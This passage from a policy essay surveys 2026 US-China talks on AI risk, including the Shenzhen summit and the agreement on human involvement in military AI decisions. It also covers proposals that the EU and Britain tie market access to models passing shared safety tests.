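Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, which will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and describes American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

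The United States and China have been negotiating directly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calling them the AI Dialogue.

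Before the next round in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that a separate "Board of Investment" would discuss market access for American companies in China. The two governments were therefore discussing safety tests and market access at the same time, but there is no sign that they connected them.

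The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance, which gives no details. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump also used the visit to oppose global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

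China is also courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A government that has built public services on a free Chinese model will be reluctant to join a coalition that might ban the next one.

The clearest calls for a condition on market access come from outside government. One is Trager and colleagues' proposal. Another, published in Just Security, would admit models to a market only if they passed safety tests. It suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually run the tests, with all governments accepting the results. It also called for the United States to use the September talks to invite China to help build the agency, but the two governments announced no such agency.

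A shared testing body would make it easier for countries to make the same demands of developers, and a small country could use its results without hiring its own experts. But each government would still need a law that let it refuse a model, and the will to enforce that law. The EU has the legal power to take a model off its market, and Britain has one of the most experienced testing institutes. They could start a coalition by agreeing that any model that failed a shared test would lose access to both markets, even if the United States and China stayed out.
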